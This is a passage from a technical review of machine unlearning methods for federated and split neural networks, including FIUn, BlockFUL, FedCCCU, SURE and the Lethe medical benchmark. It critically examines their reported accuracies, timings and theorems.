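All twelve pairs match in this way, which would not happen if they had been measured separately on different data. The parallel times may be the sequential ones with the waiting time subtracted. FIUn's times in the same test, between 0.07 and 0.19 seconds, are the same as AlexNet's in the federated overlap test, partly in a different order. DenseNet-161 takes two to five seconds elsewhere. These figures suggest that FIUn was up to 14,000 times as fast as retraining, but that speedup is unreliable.

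The data-parallel overlap times on TinyImageNet differ from the corresponding federated times by the same 1,000 and 2,000 seconds. The main data-parallel test, which used AlexNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, doesn't show this pattern, so its results are more credible.

### Testing the headline claims

Liu and colleagues report that FIUn has an average retained accuracy of 94.53% when it removes a single class, but that figure covers only AlexNet on CIFAR-100. Including ResNet-18 lowers it to 94.0%. Their TinyImageNet figure of 79.49% covers only DenseNet-161, and including ResNet-18 raises it to 89.0%. The average over all networks, both datasets and all four kinds of training in the paper is 91.5%. The November 2025 revision of *Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeats the 94.53% figure and links to the code, so others can rerun the tests.

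They also claim a speed-up of 99% over alternative methods. This holds against retraining, but FIUn's advantage over simpler methods is much smaller. In the federated test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, FIUn took 0.68 seconds to remove one class from the first model and 0.99 seconds from the third, while fine-tuning took 0.74 and 1.74 seconds. Gradient ascent took 2.45 to 3.42 seconds. FIUn was also more accurate than both methods, which is a stronger argument for it than speed.

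The times exclude calculating each model's own importance values, which owners are assumed to do before anyone requests a removal. This calculation takes roughly one pass through the training data, while retraining AlexNet takes 200. That suggests about 0.15 extra seconds per model in the data-parallel test, so FIUn would still be around a hundred times as fast as retraining. The larger burden is organisational, because every owner has to recalculate these values after each update and store them while the model is in use.

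All accuracies were measured on training pictures. This makes the test stricter for the forget class, because a model that no longer recognises the trucks it trained on is unlikely to recognise new ones. The test is easier for the retained classes, since most of the original models labelled nearly all their training pictures correctly, which image classifiers rarely do on new pictures from CIFAR-100. Users could notice a larger or smaller loss of accuracy than the tables show.

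FIUn's most serious limitation is that it changes only the last layer, so the hidden layers keep everything they learned about trucks. It may do little more than suppress one output. Suppose 100 classes have equally many pictures and the last layer has finished training. On truck pictures, the model's probability for "truck" then falls short of 1 by an average of 99 times the average probability it gives "truck" on other pictures. Weights leading to "truck" therefore tend to matter far more for trucks than for the training data as a whole, and most of them probably exceed the threshold. An operator could get nearly the same result without computing importance values, by deleting the "truck" output. Liu and colleagues compare FIUn with fine-tuning, gradient ascent and distillation, but not with this control.

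When they removed 15 classes, results became worse as they corrected more layers, going from the last layer to the last four, the last seven and finally all layers. They conclude that the last layer is the right place for the correction. But they used the same settings throughout, and shrinking a weight to a tenth of its value may do far more damage in a hidden layer, where many classes share that weight. A gentler rule might have worked better there.

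### Correcting models without a central server

In ordinary federated averaging, the server determines which version of each model is valid, but some federations have no server. *BlockFUL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a blockchain, a shared record that many participants store. Each block contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous block, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed.

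In BlockFUL, each user tests a random selection of other users' models on its own data, averages the best ones, trains the result further and publishes it. The blockchain records where each model is stored and which models it inherited from. These records form an inheritance graph that every user can read, so users can find the affected models without a server.

The difficulty is that a blockchain prevents changes, while unlearning requires them. BlockFUL solves this with a chameleon hash, which allows the holder of a secret key to replace an entry without changing its fingerprint. If $T$ is the old entry and $v$ a random number stored with it, the key makes it possible to find a new number $v'$ for the new entry $T'$ such that

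$$\mathrm{CH}(T', v') = \mathrm{CH}(T, v)$$

All later blocks then remain valid. An elected committee of users holds the key and must agree on every change. The system tolerates a limited fraction of dishonest members.

### One agreement or many

The committee can organise the correction in two ways, which BlockFUL calls sequential and parallel unlearning. In sequential unlearning, the first user retrains its model without the class, and the committee checks and records the new version. Each user whose model inherited from it then averages the corrected parent models, retrains the result on its retained data and publishes it. The committee has to agree again for each model, and all the users involved have to take part.

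In parallel unlearning, only the first user retrains. The committee uses the resulting change, $\Delta$, to calculate a correction for every descendant and then records all the new versions after a single agreement. If $K$ models in $L$ blocks need correcting and each inherited from $N$ others on average, the work is:

| | Parallel | Sequential | Parallel, example | Sequential, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
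| Hash updates | $K+L$ | $2K$ | 14 | 20 |
| Agreements | 1 | $K$ | 1 | 10 |
| Model transfers | $2K$ | $2K + N(K-1)$ | 20 | 38 |

The example has ten models in four blocks, each with two parents. Agreement is the slowest step, since one agreement took 92% longer than one hash update. Parallel unlearning reduced the time for blockchain operations by up to 75.8% when each model had its own block, and by up to 78.1% when several models shared one. Liu and colleagues also report a 124% reduction in another test with two models, but a duration can't fall by more than 100%, so these percentages need some caution.

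BlockFUL's parallel correction does much more damage than FIUn's. In a network of 14 users, removing one class from ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 gave these results for three models:

| | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy | Time for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, by retraining | 0% | 95.9–99.99% | 951 s |
| Parallel | 6.8–8.4% | 52.8–60.6% | 32 s |

The parallel correction was 30 times as fast as retraining, but its retained accuracy was around 40 points lower. On Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 did better, with retained accuracy of 82% to 86% and forget accuracy of at most 6.3%.

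Removing more classes sometimes ruined the model's accuracy on the classes that remained. After four CIFAR-10 classes were removed from MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, one model scored 16.58% on the other six, no better than always giving the same label. Its forget accuracy of zero therefore doesn't show that unlearning succeeded.

The AlexNet results on Fashion-MNIST may be unreliable. Of the 36 accuracies given for the original models and for the retrained models on the retained classes, 35 are identical to those for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 in the FIUn experiments. Two different datasets are very unlikely to produce the same values to two decimal places, so the ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 results are safer evidence.

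### Why passing on the change is inaccurate

BlockFUL calls its parallel correction gradient ascent, but the committee in fact passes on shares of the first user's change. A model that averaged two parents gets half of what each parent got. For model $y$, the correction adds up the shares along all paths from the first model:

$$w_y' = w_y + \alpha\,\Delta \sum_{\text{paths to } y}\;\prod_{j \text{ on the path}} \frac{1}{N_j}$$

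$N_j$ is the number of models that model $j$ averaged, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. The formula models inheritance as averaging alone and leaves out the training each user did afterwards. Subtracting old updates has the same error.

Liu and colleagues argue that the corrections eventually become small enough to ignore. If every model has at least two parents, the share along a single path falls by at least half with each generation. With a change of size 8 and a threshold of 1, the correction would stop after three generations.

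But the number of paths can grow as fast as the share along each path shrinks. Suppose A and B each average the first model with an unrelated one, so each gets half the change. If C then averages A and B, it gets a quarter through each, for a total of half. In ordinary federated averaging with 20 equal clients, the global model gets a twentieth of one client's change and passes it on to all 20 clients, so their average in the next round still contains a twentieth. Because the share does not shrink, a correction that stops after a fixed number of generations would leave out models that need it.

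FIUn's rule doesn't divide the correction among descendants, so it avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues also describe a version without a server, in which the owners of the discovery nodes publish $\hat F$ and everyone else corrects their own models. This version needs no agreement, but nothing ensures that every owner applies the correction. BlockFUL can use other unlearning methods in place of its own, so a committee could apply FIUn to all the models and record them after one agreement, provided every owner had published their model's importance values. Neither paper tests this combination.

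BlockFUL also keeps the uncorrected models. Users can see only the live chain, which contains the latest version of each model, but a separate archive chain preserves every version from before and after unlearning so that auditors can trace what changed. Anyone who gains access to the archive can therefore use models that still recognise the class. If the law requires the operator to destroy those models, correcting the live chain is not enough.

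## When the correction reaches only part of the system

The methods described so far work best when every client deletes the class and every machine receives the corrected model. Often only some of them do. One client may delete its examples while the others keep theirs, or a phone may reconnect weeks later with its old data. In systems that split the model between clients and a server, the operator may be able to change only one part.

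### One client deletes the class and the others keep it

In the experiments of *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*, only the client that requests a removal retrains, after deleting its own examples of class 0. The other clients keep the model they already have, and the server averages the clients' models until the result converges.

The clients also differ more than in tests that divide a single image collection. In one test, three clients hold handwritten digits from MNIST, three hold photographed house numbers, and three hold postal digits from USPS, all labelled 0 to 9. In two further tests, five clients hold small pictures from CIFAR and five hold larger photographs from ImageNet. One of these tests uses the 9 classes that ImageNet shares with CIFAR-10, and the other uses the 65 it shares with CIFAR-100.

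The researchers compared deletion with two alternatives. In relabelling, client 1 gives its class-0 pictures random other labels. In zeroing, the operator finds the neurons (single units of the network) that respond most to class 0 and sets them to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| | Before | Deletion | Relabelling | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, class 0 at client 1 | 98.95 | 97.90 | 96.50 | 0.00 |
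| Digits, overall | 94.09 | 95.70 | 95.59 | 87.16 |
| 9 image classes, class 0 at client 1 | 94.33 | 82.77 | 83.67 | 7.94 |
| 9 image classes, overall | 90.88 | 88.46 | 88.62 | 73.66 |
| 65 image classes, class 0 at client 1 | 62.86 | 45.71 | 51.43 | 0.00 |
| 65 image classes, overall | 69.46 | 72.99 | 69.90 | 60.31 |

On digits, deletion lowered client 1's accuracy on zeros by only one point, because the other eight clients still trained the model on them. Zeroing lowered that accuracy to 0% at all nine clients, including the eight that had not requested any change.

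Losing the digit 0 could by itself account for the seven-point fall in overall accuracy after zeroing, if the overall figure includes that digit, because it makes up roughly a tenth of the pictures. The researchers instead attribute the fall to damage to the other digits. Damage to other classes is clearer in the image tests, where class 0 is one of 65 and can account for only about one of the nine points lost.

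With nine image classes, deletion reduced accuracy on class 0, but not especially at the client that requested it. Client 1, which made the request, lost 12 percentage points, while the other nine clients lost 14 on average. The largest drop, from 100% to 73.91% at client 9, probably represents only 6 of 23 images, since 17/23 is 73.91%.

Forgetting alone does not explain the results for the postal clients. Before the removal, the model recognised only 26% to 29% of their zeros. It recognised 52% to 54% after client 1 deleted its own zeros, and about 90% after client 1 relabelled its zeros as other digits. The original model had probably not finished learning the postal digits, and the extra rounds of training helped. A control with the same extra rounds and no deletion would separate the effect of the extra training from that of the removal.

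### Two readings of the same result

Whether the deletion failed depends on the purpose of client 1's request. If the purpose was to remove class 0 from the whole federation, an accuracy of 97.90% is a complete failure. The right comparison is then a model retrained without any client's examples of class 0, which would never predict that class. Eight of the nine clients holding the class never received the request.

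If client 1 wanted to withdraw only its own zeros, which is what *SCALE* means by class unlearning, 97.90% is about what one should expect. In that case, zeroing fails, because it removes a class that the other eight clients still need.

The researchers criticise deletion because the model forgets too little at client 1, and zeroing because it forgets too much at the other clients. It is hard to see how any method could avoid both problems, because all the clients share one model. That model can't recognise client 2's images of zeros and fail on client 1's unless the two sets look different. If they look alike, client 1 would need its own model.

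Even for a simple withdrawal, the 97.90% doesn't rule out some remaining influence from client 1's zeros, because the other clients kept parameters that those zeros had helped to shape. Checking this would require retraining all nine clients from scratch without client 1's zeros, and the benchmark doesn't include such a run.

### FedCCCU: cutting only the neurons one client depends on

The researchers propose a more selective form of zeroing, Federated Cross-Client-Constrains Unlearning (FedCCCU). Each client scores the neurons on its own data. For a given picture and class, it raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up the gradients of the class's probability along the way. It averages the results over its pictures and uploads the highest-scoring neurons for each class. For every neuron on the class-0 lists, the server then computes

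$$R = \frac{S_{\text{max other}}}{S_{\text{forget}}}$$

where $S_{\text{forget}}$ is the neuron's score at the client that asked and $S_{\text{max other}}$ is its highest score at any other client. A neuron that scores 8 at client 1 and at most 2 elsewhere has a ratio of 0.25. If another client also gives it 8, the ratio is 1. The server sets the neurons with the lowest ratios to zero.

These are the results for nine image classes, in per cent. The last row is the average of the eight accuracies that the researchers list for client 1:

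| | Before | Deletion | Zeroing | FedCCCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, client 1 (asked) | 94.33 | 82.77 | 7.94 | 16.55 |
| Class 0, client 2 | 100.00 | 77.78 | 5.56 | 27.78 |
| Class 0, client 3 | 94.05 | 83.78 | 9.73 | 20.54 |
| Other eight classes, client 1 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 82.9 | 92.7 |

FedCCCU loses about one point of accuracy on the other classes, compared with eleven for plain zeroing. It does not preserve class 0 for the other clients, although the ratio is meant to do this. Client 2 never asked for a removal, but its accuracy on the class fell from 100% to 28%. Clients 1 to 3 all hold CIFAR-10 pictures, so few neurons can matter only to client 1's examples. The server cuts a fixed number of neurons even if all the ratios are close to 1.

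The method therefore removes too much when a client is only withdrawing its own examples, but not enough when an operator wants the class gone.

The 65-class results don't settle the question, because they seem to leave out client 1, which requested the removal. The class-0 accuracies listed for clients 1 to 3 match those the researchers report elsewhere for clients 3 to 5. FedCCCU left two of these accuracies unchanged and lowered the third from 76.74% to 55.81%. That would be a good result for uninvolved clients, but it doesn't show whether client 1 forgot the class.

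### What a removal costs clients that did not ask

The argument for having only one client do the work is that it is fairer to the others. If one hospital out of twenty withdraws its data, full retraining makes the other nineteen repeat months of computation. FedCCCU avoids the retraining, though every client still has to score the neurons in its model.

In *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) retrain with only a few of the remaining clients. Their method, PDF, uses records from the original training to rank clients, placing highest those whose data are informative for the whole federation but have little connection to the departing client. The top few then retrain for a small number of rounds. Using only a few clients also helps when many are offline. PDF is designed for removing a client, and it would need a different ranking to remove a class that most clients hold.

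Wen and colleagues distinguish fairness in efficiency from fairness in performance. Under the exact method they compared with *FedShard*, removal time varied enormously depending on which client made the request. Accuracy losses can also be uneven. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Federated Unlearning: a Perspective of Stability and Fairness* (2024), the clients that lost the most accuracy were those whose data resembled that of the two departing clients. The losses scored 10.23 for unevenness after retraining and 6.91 with the paper's proposed method.

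Retraining is the usual standard for forgetting, but it is not the fairest outcome for the clients that remain. A method that spreads the losses more evenly has to produce a model that differs from the retrained one. Some unevenness is unavoidable when an operator removes a class everywhere. If the class is trucks, for example, a client whose data is mostly trucks loses most of the benefit it got from the model.

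### A late client that still trains on the class

Suppose all clients but one have deleted their truck examples. The last client was offline during the removal. When it reconnects, it downloads the corrected model and trains on its truck examples as before.

Let $r$ measure how strongly the shared model recognises trucks, from 0 in the corrected model to 1 in the old one. In every round, the late client brings its own copy back to 1. If its averaging weight is $\lambda$ and the other clients leave $r$ alone, then

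$$r_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,r_t + \lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_t = 1-(1-\lambda)^t$$

With 20 equal clients, $\lambda$ is 1/20. If the late client has 3,000 examples and the other 19 have 1,000 each, it is 3/22. The last column assumes equal clients again, but the other 19 now reduce $r$ by a tenth in each round, for instance because their training on cars lowers the score for "truck":

| Rounds | Weight 1/20 | Weight 3/22 | Weight 1/20, others push back |
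|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| In the long run | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |

If the model answers "truck" once $r$ exceeds 0.5, the class returns after 14 rounds in the first case and after 5 in the second. In the third case, forget accuracy stays at zero even though the late client's truck images keep influencing the parameters. A real network will not follow such a simple rule, but a single client can clearly affect the model. Romandini and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 with strong label skew and tested it on one client's training pictures. Accuracy was 94.6% with that client in training and 67.3% without it. It jumped in the rounds when the client participated and declined slowly in between.

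Some federations accept late updates but give them less weight. In *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021), the weight of an update that is $\tau$ versions out of date shrinks by the factor

$$s(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\tau}}$$

An update that is three versions old gets half weight, and one that is 99 versions old gets a tenth. This hardly helps against the late client, because the discount affects only its first upload. The client then starts from the current model, so $\tau$ returns to about zero and its trucks get full weight again.

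If clients send only the changes to their parameters, the first upload from a client with an old model may be harmless, because that model already recognises trucks and has little to change. After the client downloads the corrected model, training on its truck examples produces large updates towards recognising trucks. Checking version numbers is therefore not enough, and the client has to delete its truck examples before the server accepts anything from it. The server can't verify the deletion directly because it never sees the data.

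### Waiting for everyone, or not

The safest policy is to pause training until every client has confirmed the deletion, but then the slowest client holds up the whole federation. *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (Cai and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to remove a client without this pause. The departing hospital runs gradient ascent on its own copy of the model while the others continue training. When it finishes, the server adopts the result as the new global model, corrects it further and sends it out. On brain scans, this took 300 seconds with five clients, compared with 1,250 seconds for a version that waits and 5,420 seconds for retraining.

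Adopting the departing client's model avoids the dilution that averaging would cause, but it also seems to discard whatever the other hospitals contributed during the ascent, since that model started from an earlier version. Training that continues during the ascent is riskier when the target is a class, because other clients might still be training on trucks and their updates could arrive after the ascent ends.

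Cai and Zhang also measured whether a removal lasts. The departing hospital had planted a trigger in its pictures. Right after projected gradient ascent, the trigger worked 35.5% of the time, close to the 30.3% rate in a retrained model. After ten more rounds of training among the remaining clients, it worked 90.7% of the time, though none of those clients had the trigger in their data. With Cai and Zhang's method, the rate stayed at 28%.

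That stability comes from the server's extra correction, which trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. The correction requires the trigger to be known. The test uses the same trigger, so it favours the method. A class has no such pattern to add to a picture or leave out, and it is unclear what would replace it.

### What an old copy reveals

A client that never reconnects keeps the old model, though it doesn't bring the class back into the new one. Anyone with both models can compare their outputs and may learn which class was removed. In a face-recognition model, that could identify the person who asked to be removed.

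Comparing the model before and after unlearning can also expose people who did not ask for their data to be removed. According to *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), the unlearned model stays confident on retained pictures it has memorised, while its confidence on pictures it never saw changes more. Someone with access to both versions can therefore better judge whether a picture was in the retained training data.

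Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, consider access to both the old and new models unrealistic, because operators normally replace the old model at once. This is reasonable for a model on a single server, but in a federation every client that took part has received the old parameters, and the operator can only ask for their deletion. Zheng and colleagues also found that the new model alone often reveals the removed class, so deleting the old copies reduces the risk without eliminating it.

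*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes the same conflict in auditing language models. If the models before and after a deletion differ enough to prove the deletion happened, they also differ enough to leak what the operator deleted. An auditor may need the old model to check the deletion, but ordinary clients don't.

### Networks divided between clients and a server

A correction can also reach only part of a single model. In split federated learning, each client holds only the first layers of the network, because its device is too weak to run the rest. The client runs a picture through these layers and sends the activations to a server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the error, updates its own layers and returns the gradient that the client needs to update the first ones. The server keeps one replica of its layers for each client. After every round, the system averages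 the clients' layers and the server's replicas separately.

Chen and colleagues study how to remove a class from such a system. An operator might change only the client part, only the server part, or both. The server's owner might change only the server part, for example, if they don't control the devices or if the devices can't train any further.

Their first theorem describes how the influence of the removed data builds up. Let $z^t$ be the complete state of both parts after $t$ rounds, and let $z_R^t$ be the state of a run without the removed data, with the same starting values and random choices. The gap is $\delta_t = z^t - z_R^t$. Each round passes on the old gap in a changed form and adds a new contribution:

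$$\delta_{t+1} = A_t\,\delta_t + b_t$$

Here $b_t$ is the difference that the removed data make in round $t$ when both versions of the round start from $z_R^t$. The matrix $A_t$ describes what a round does to a gap that already exists. Starting from $\delta_0 = 0$, this gives

$$\delta_T = b_{T-1} + A_{T-1}\,b_{T-2} + A_{T-1}A_{T-2}\,b_{T-3} + \dots + A_{T-1}\cdots A_1\,b_0$$

In the earlier one-parameter example, where clients A and B moved $w$ from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, each round halves the existing gap and then adds $b = 1$. After three rounds the gap is ¼ + ½ + 1 = 1.75. Removing the last round's contribution exactly would still leave a gap of 0.75.

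If round $t$ multiplies a gap by at most $L_t$, the contribution of an early round can grow by at most the product of all later factors. With a factor of 0.9 per round, at most 0.5% of a contribution remains after 50 rounds, while with 1.1 it could be 117 times as large. The theorem does not establish which case is closer to a real network. It also holds for ordinary federated averaging, but split networks differ in that $A_t$ connects the two parts. The gradient for the client's layers depends on the server's layers and vice versa, so the removed data influence each part through the other even though the system averages them separately.

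### What changing one part can achieve

The second theorem limits what an operator can achieve by changing only some of the parameters. Let $F(\theta)$ be the model's outputs on a set of evaluation pictures, $\theta^*$ the trained parameters and $\theta^R$ the retrained ones. Retraining would change the outputs by $r = F(\theta^R) - F(\theta^*)$. Small changes to the permitted part can produce some of this change but usually not all of it. Let $d_M$ be the size of what they can't produce. If the operator moves the parameters by at most a distance $\rho$, the smallest possible difference from the retrained model's outputs satisfies

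$$\mathcal{E}_M(\rho) \ge \max\!\left(0,\; d_M - \frac{L\rho^2}{2}\right)$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the effect of a parameter change can itself change. With $d_M = 3$ and $L = 2$, a correction within distance 1 must miss the retrained model by at least 2. Within distance 2, the bound is zero and rules out nothing. The theorem therefore applies to small corrections, not to retraining a part from scratch. Changing both parts can never be worse than changing one, because it includes both options.

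A third result concerns accuracy on the retained data. Near the retrained model, Chen and colleagues approximate the retained error by a quadratic function. If the server part stays frozen at a distance $e_S$ from its retrained values, the lowest extra error the client part can reach is

$$\mathcal{R}_C = \tfrac12\, e_S^{\top}\left(H_{SS} - H_{SC}H_{CC}^{-1}H_{CS}\right) e_S$$

The matrices $H$ describe the curvature of the error within each part and between the two. If each part has one parameter, the curvature is 2 within each part and 1 between them, and $e_S = 1$, then the extra error is 0.75 after the client part adjusts. It would be 1 without that adjustment, so the adjustment removes only a quarter of the extra error.

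The formula predicts extra error whenever the frozen part differs from its retrained values. This follows from assuming a single best solution, but real networks have many that are about equally good. In the experiments, freezing one part had almost no effect on retained accuracy.

### Why a frozen output part keeps the class alive

For the class-removal tests, Chen and colleagues removed class 0 under strong label skew (α = 0.1). The digit network kept its first convolutional block on the clients. For CIFAR-10, the clients held the first layers of a ResNet-18, up to and including the first residual block. Each column shows which part the researchers reset to its starting values and retrained without the class:

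| | Client part | Server part | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, forget accuracy | 99.43% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, retained accuracy | 99.23% | 99.11% | 99.12% |
| CIFAR-10, forget accuracy | 33.67% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, retained accuracy | 81.14% | 81.29% | 81.18% |

In the first column, the client part was never trained on a zero, yet the model recognises nearly all of them. The server part is frozen and still contains the old connections from certain strokes and curves to the answer "0". To classify the digits 1 to 9 correctly, the client part's new first layers have to produce signals that these old connections can use, so they learn to detect much the same strokes as before. A picture of a zero then produces the familiar signals, and the server part outputs "0".

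The retraining does not counteract this, because the retained pictures lower the score for "0" only on the digits 1 to 9, where it was already low. If the server part starts from scratch instead, the output for "0" has none of its old connections, and training only lowers it.

How much of the class survives depends on how closely the new first layers reproduce the old signals. Chen and colleagues also ran tests in which each client held only one class, so that removing a client removed its class. After retraining only the client part, the model still recognised 97% of images of the removed digit on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it recognised 5.6% of images of the removed class with ResNet-18 and none with a smaller network. Retraining the client part while the output part stays frozen therefore doesn't reliably remove the class.

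*FedCARE* does the reverse during recovery, freezing the early layers and training only the last one. This is safer for the model's predictions. But zero accuracy on the forgotten class after retraining only the server's part is also incomplete evidence of removal, because the clients' layers keep whatever they learned from that class.

### SURE: weakening one layer, then recovering

Chen and colleagues' method, SURE, avoids retraining either part from scratch. Clients run their forget-class and retained images through the network, and the system scores each parameter by its squared gradient times its squared value. It scales these scores to between 0 and 1 to get each parameter's importance for the forget class, $R_F$, and its importance for each client's retained data. The combined retained importance, $R_R$, is roughly the average of the clients' values minus the spread between them, so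 it is high only for parameters that matter to most clients.

SURE then picks the single layer with the highest average $R_F$ among those it may change. With the default setting, it multiplies each parameter in that layer by

$$1 - R_F\,(1-R_R)\,(1+R_F)$$

| $R_F$ | $R_R$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

SURE reverses the sign of parameters that matter only to the forget class and keeps most of the value of those that also matter to the retained classes. It then runs up to 40 recovery rounds, in which parameters important to the forget class change more slowly. At the end, it selects the round with the best validation accuracy among those in which the model has forgotten the class, so someone must keep a few forget-class images until then.

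These are the results when the methods could change both parts. The average gap is the mean difference from retraining over four measures, which include a membership inference test:

| | MNIST, forget accuracy | CIFAR-10, forget accuracy | CIFAR-10, retained accuracy | CIFAR-10, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 0% | 81.18% | |
| SURE | 0% | 0.10% | 83.72% | 1.15 points |
| FedOSD | 99.28% | 0% | 82.40% | 0.61 points |
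| Weight negation | 1.87% | 0% | 83.59% | 1.52 points |
| FedCARE | 91.81% | 15.50% | 82.13% | 4.97 points |

SURE and weight negation remove the class almost completely from both networks, though on CIFAR-10 FedOSD comes closer to retraining. FedOSD and FedCARE fail on MNIST, probably because the classifier's predictions have probabilities so close to 1 that these two methods start with gradients too small to have much effect. Chen and colleagues did their own adaptation of all these methods to split networks, which may also have put the methods at a disadvantage.

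When SURE could change only the client part, it left forget accuracy at 99.43% on MNIST and 41.60% on CIFAR-10. Its average gap on MNIST was still the smallest of any method, at 0.18 points, because it was compared with a model in which only the client part had been retrained. That model also recognised 99.43% of the zeros. A small gap from such a reference shows that a method does about as well as the restriction allows, even if the restriction prevents forgetting altogether. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the same as matching full retraining.

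The published data-transfer figures are for removing a client from the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. SURE sent 218 GB when it could change both parts of the model, compared with 213 GB for plain fine-tuning. When only the server part was trainable, SURE sent 112 GB and fine-tuning sent 106 GB. Scoring the parameters therefore added only 5 to 6 GB.

Most of this traffic is activations. At the cut after the first block, each picture produces 65,536 numbers, or about 0.26 MB. Sending them for 45,000 pictures takes about 12 GB, and returning the gradients takes about another 12 GB. The parameters of the whole network take up only 45 MB. If the clients' layers are frozen, no gradients need to return, which halves the traffic.

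Retraining only the server part therefore uses fewer resources and is also the option that stops the model from predicting the class. The clients must still be online, because only they can turn their retained images into activations.

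## Testing whether the class is gone

Most of the results so far rely on forget accuracy, but an operator can reduce that to zero just by deleting the class's output unit, the part of the last layer that computes its score.

Take a classifier with three hidden features and three classes. The score for "truck" is the sum of the wheel and cargo-bed features, the score for "car" is twice the wheel feature, and the score for "cat" is twice the fur feature:

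| Picture | Wheels | Cargo bed | Fur | "Truck" | "Car" | "Cat" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | truck |
| Car | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | car |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | cat |

Without the "truck" output, the model classifies the truck as a car and still gets the other two right. Forget accuracy is 0% and retained accuracy is 100%, and a model retrained without trucks would probably make the same mistake. But the cargo-bed feature still has the value 3 for the truck and 0 for everything else, so anyone who connects a new output to it can recognise trucks again.

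After the deletion, neither remaining score uses the cargo-bed feature, so its value could change without affecting any answer. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, turn this into a general proof. Let $W$ be the weights of the last layer and $h$ the features of a picture. If $z_0$ is a direction with $Wz_0 = 0$, then

$$W(h + z_0) = Wh$$

Two models can therefore agree on every output while their hidden features differ.

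Real networks behave much like the example. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used random replacement labels to remove a class from a ResNet-18 that they had trained on CIFAR-10 on a single machine. Forget accuracy was 0% whether they changed all the layers or only the last one. Retained accuracy was 92.9% when they changed all the layers and 93.4% when they changed only the last. By accuracy alone, the model with untouched hidden layers looks slightly better.

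### Class removal on medical images

The medical benchmark *Lethe* compares twelve federated methods, but its class-removal test on images includes only four: gradient ascent, channel pruning, FedCARE (ascent that avoids harming the other classes) and FedQUIT.

FedQUIT is a form of distillation in which the model learns to imitate its original outputs with the score of the true class suppressed. Suppose the original model gives a truck scores of 5 for "truck", 3 for "car" and 1 for "cat". Without "truck", the target probabilities would be 88% for "car" and 12% for "cat". FedQUIT first divides the scores by a temperature, which was 4 in these tests, and this softens the probabilities to 62% and 38%. Every client can compute these targets from its own copy of the original model, so the clients don't have to agree on a replacement class.

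The researchers divided each image collection among 20 clients with strong label skew (α = 0.1) and trained a small convolutional network for 150 rounds. They then removed class 2, and repeated everything with three random seeds. Forget accuracy was near zero throughout. Retained accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | Abdominal CT | Colon tissue | Retinal scans | Endoscopy (Kvasir) |
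|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 64.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| Channel pruning | 65.0 | 71.9 | 57.9 | 51.4 | 62.1 |
| FedQUIT | 64.9 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 51.7 | 57.3 |
| FedCARE | 27.3 | 8.5 | 18.7 | 51.1 | 13.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.8 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 37.3 | 14.4 |

Pruning stays within about 1.5 points of retraining on all five collections, and FedQUIT does so on four. Their small leads on blood cells are too small to be meaningful, since both methods varied by about seven points between seeds. FedQUIT's six-point loss on the endoscopy images is real, because results there varied by less than one point.

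Gradient ascent ruined the classifier. The classifier's accuracy was the same for all three seeds, which suggests that it gave every picture the same label. FedCARE's accuracy on the retinal scans also didn't vary across seeds, yet it matched retraining. The retrained model had probably learned little more about those scans than which label is most common, so they are of little use for comparing methods.

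FedCARE's results are hard to reconcile with those in *FedCARE*, where the method came within 0.1 points of retraining on CIFAR-10 under equally strong skew. The two tests used different networks, images and recovery schedules. Skew seems to play a part. *Lethe* also tested removing a client, and on colon tissue FedCARE's retained accuracy was 21.5% under strong skew (α = 0.1), against 55.3% for retraining. Under milder skew (α = 0.5) it was 68.0%, slightly more than retraining. An operator should be cautious about using FedCARE on data that resemble neither test.

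*Lethe* mainly concludes that whether a benchmark can distinguish between methods depends on the difficulty of the removal rather than the choice of method. This is convincing for the easiest removals. On colon tissue, the original model recognised only 5% of the departing client's pictures, so there was almost nothing to forget. But class removal mostly separates the methods that wreck the model from those that don't, and client removal does that too. Class removal shows a clear difference between pruning and FedQUIT on only one of five collections.

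### When one client holds the whole class

A further test in *Lethe* removes a client that is the only holder of some class. The client may hold other classes as well, so the request is a client removal that takes a class with it. Only retained accuracy is available, so the test can't show how well each method forgot the class:

| | Blood cells | Abdominal CT | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 67.4% | 76.0% | 54.7% |
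| FedEraser | 69.8% | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| FedRecovery | 70.1% | 77.1% | 54.5% |
| PUF | 69.7% | 77.1% | 54.5% |
| FedDNI | 69.2% | 77.3% | 53.6% |
| FUSED | 68.9% | 77.0% | 53.3% |
| FedQUIT | 65.6% | 76.7% | 54.3% |
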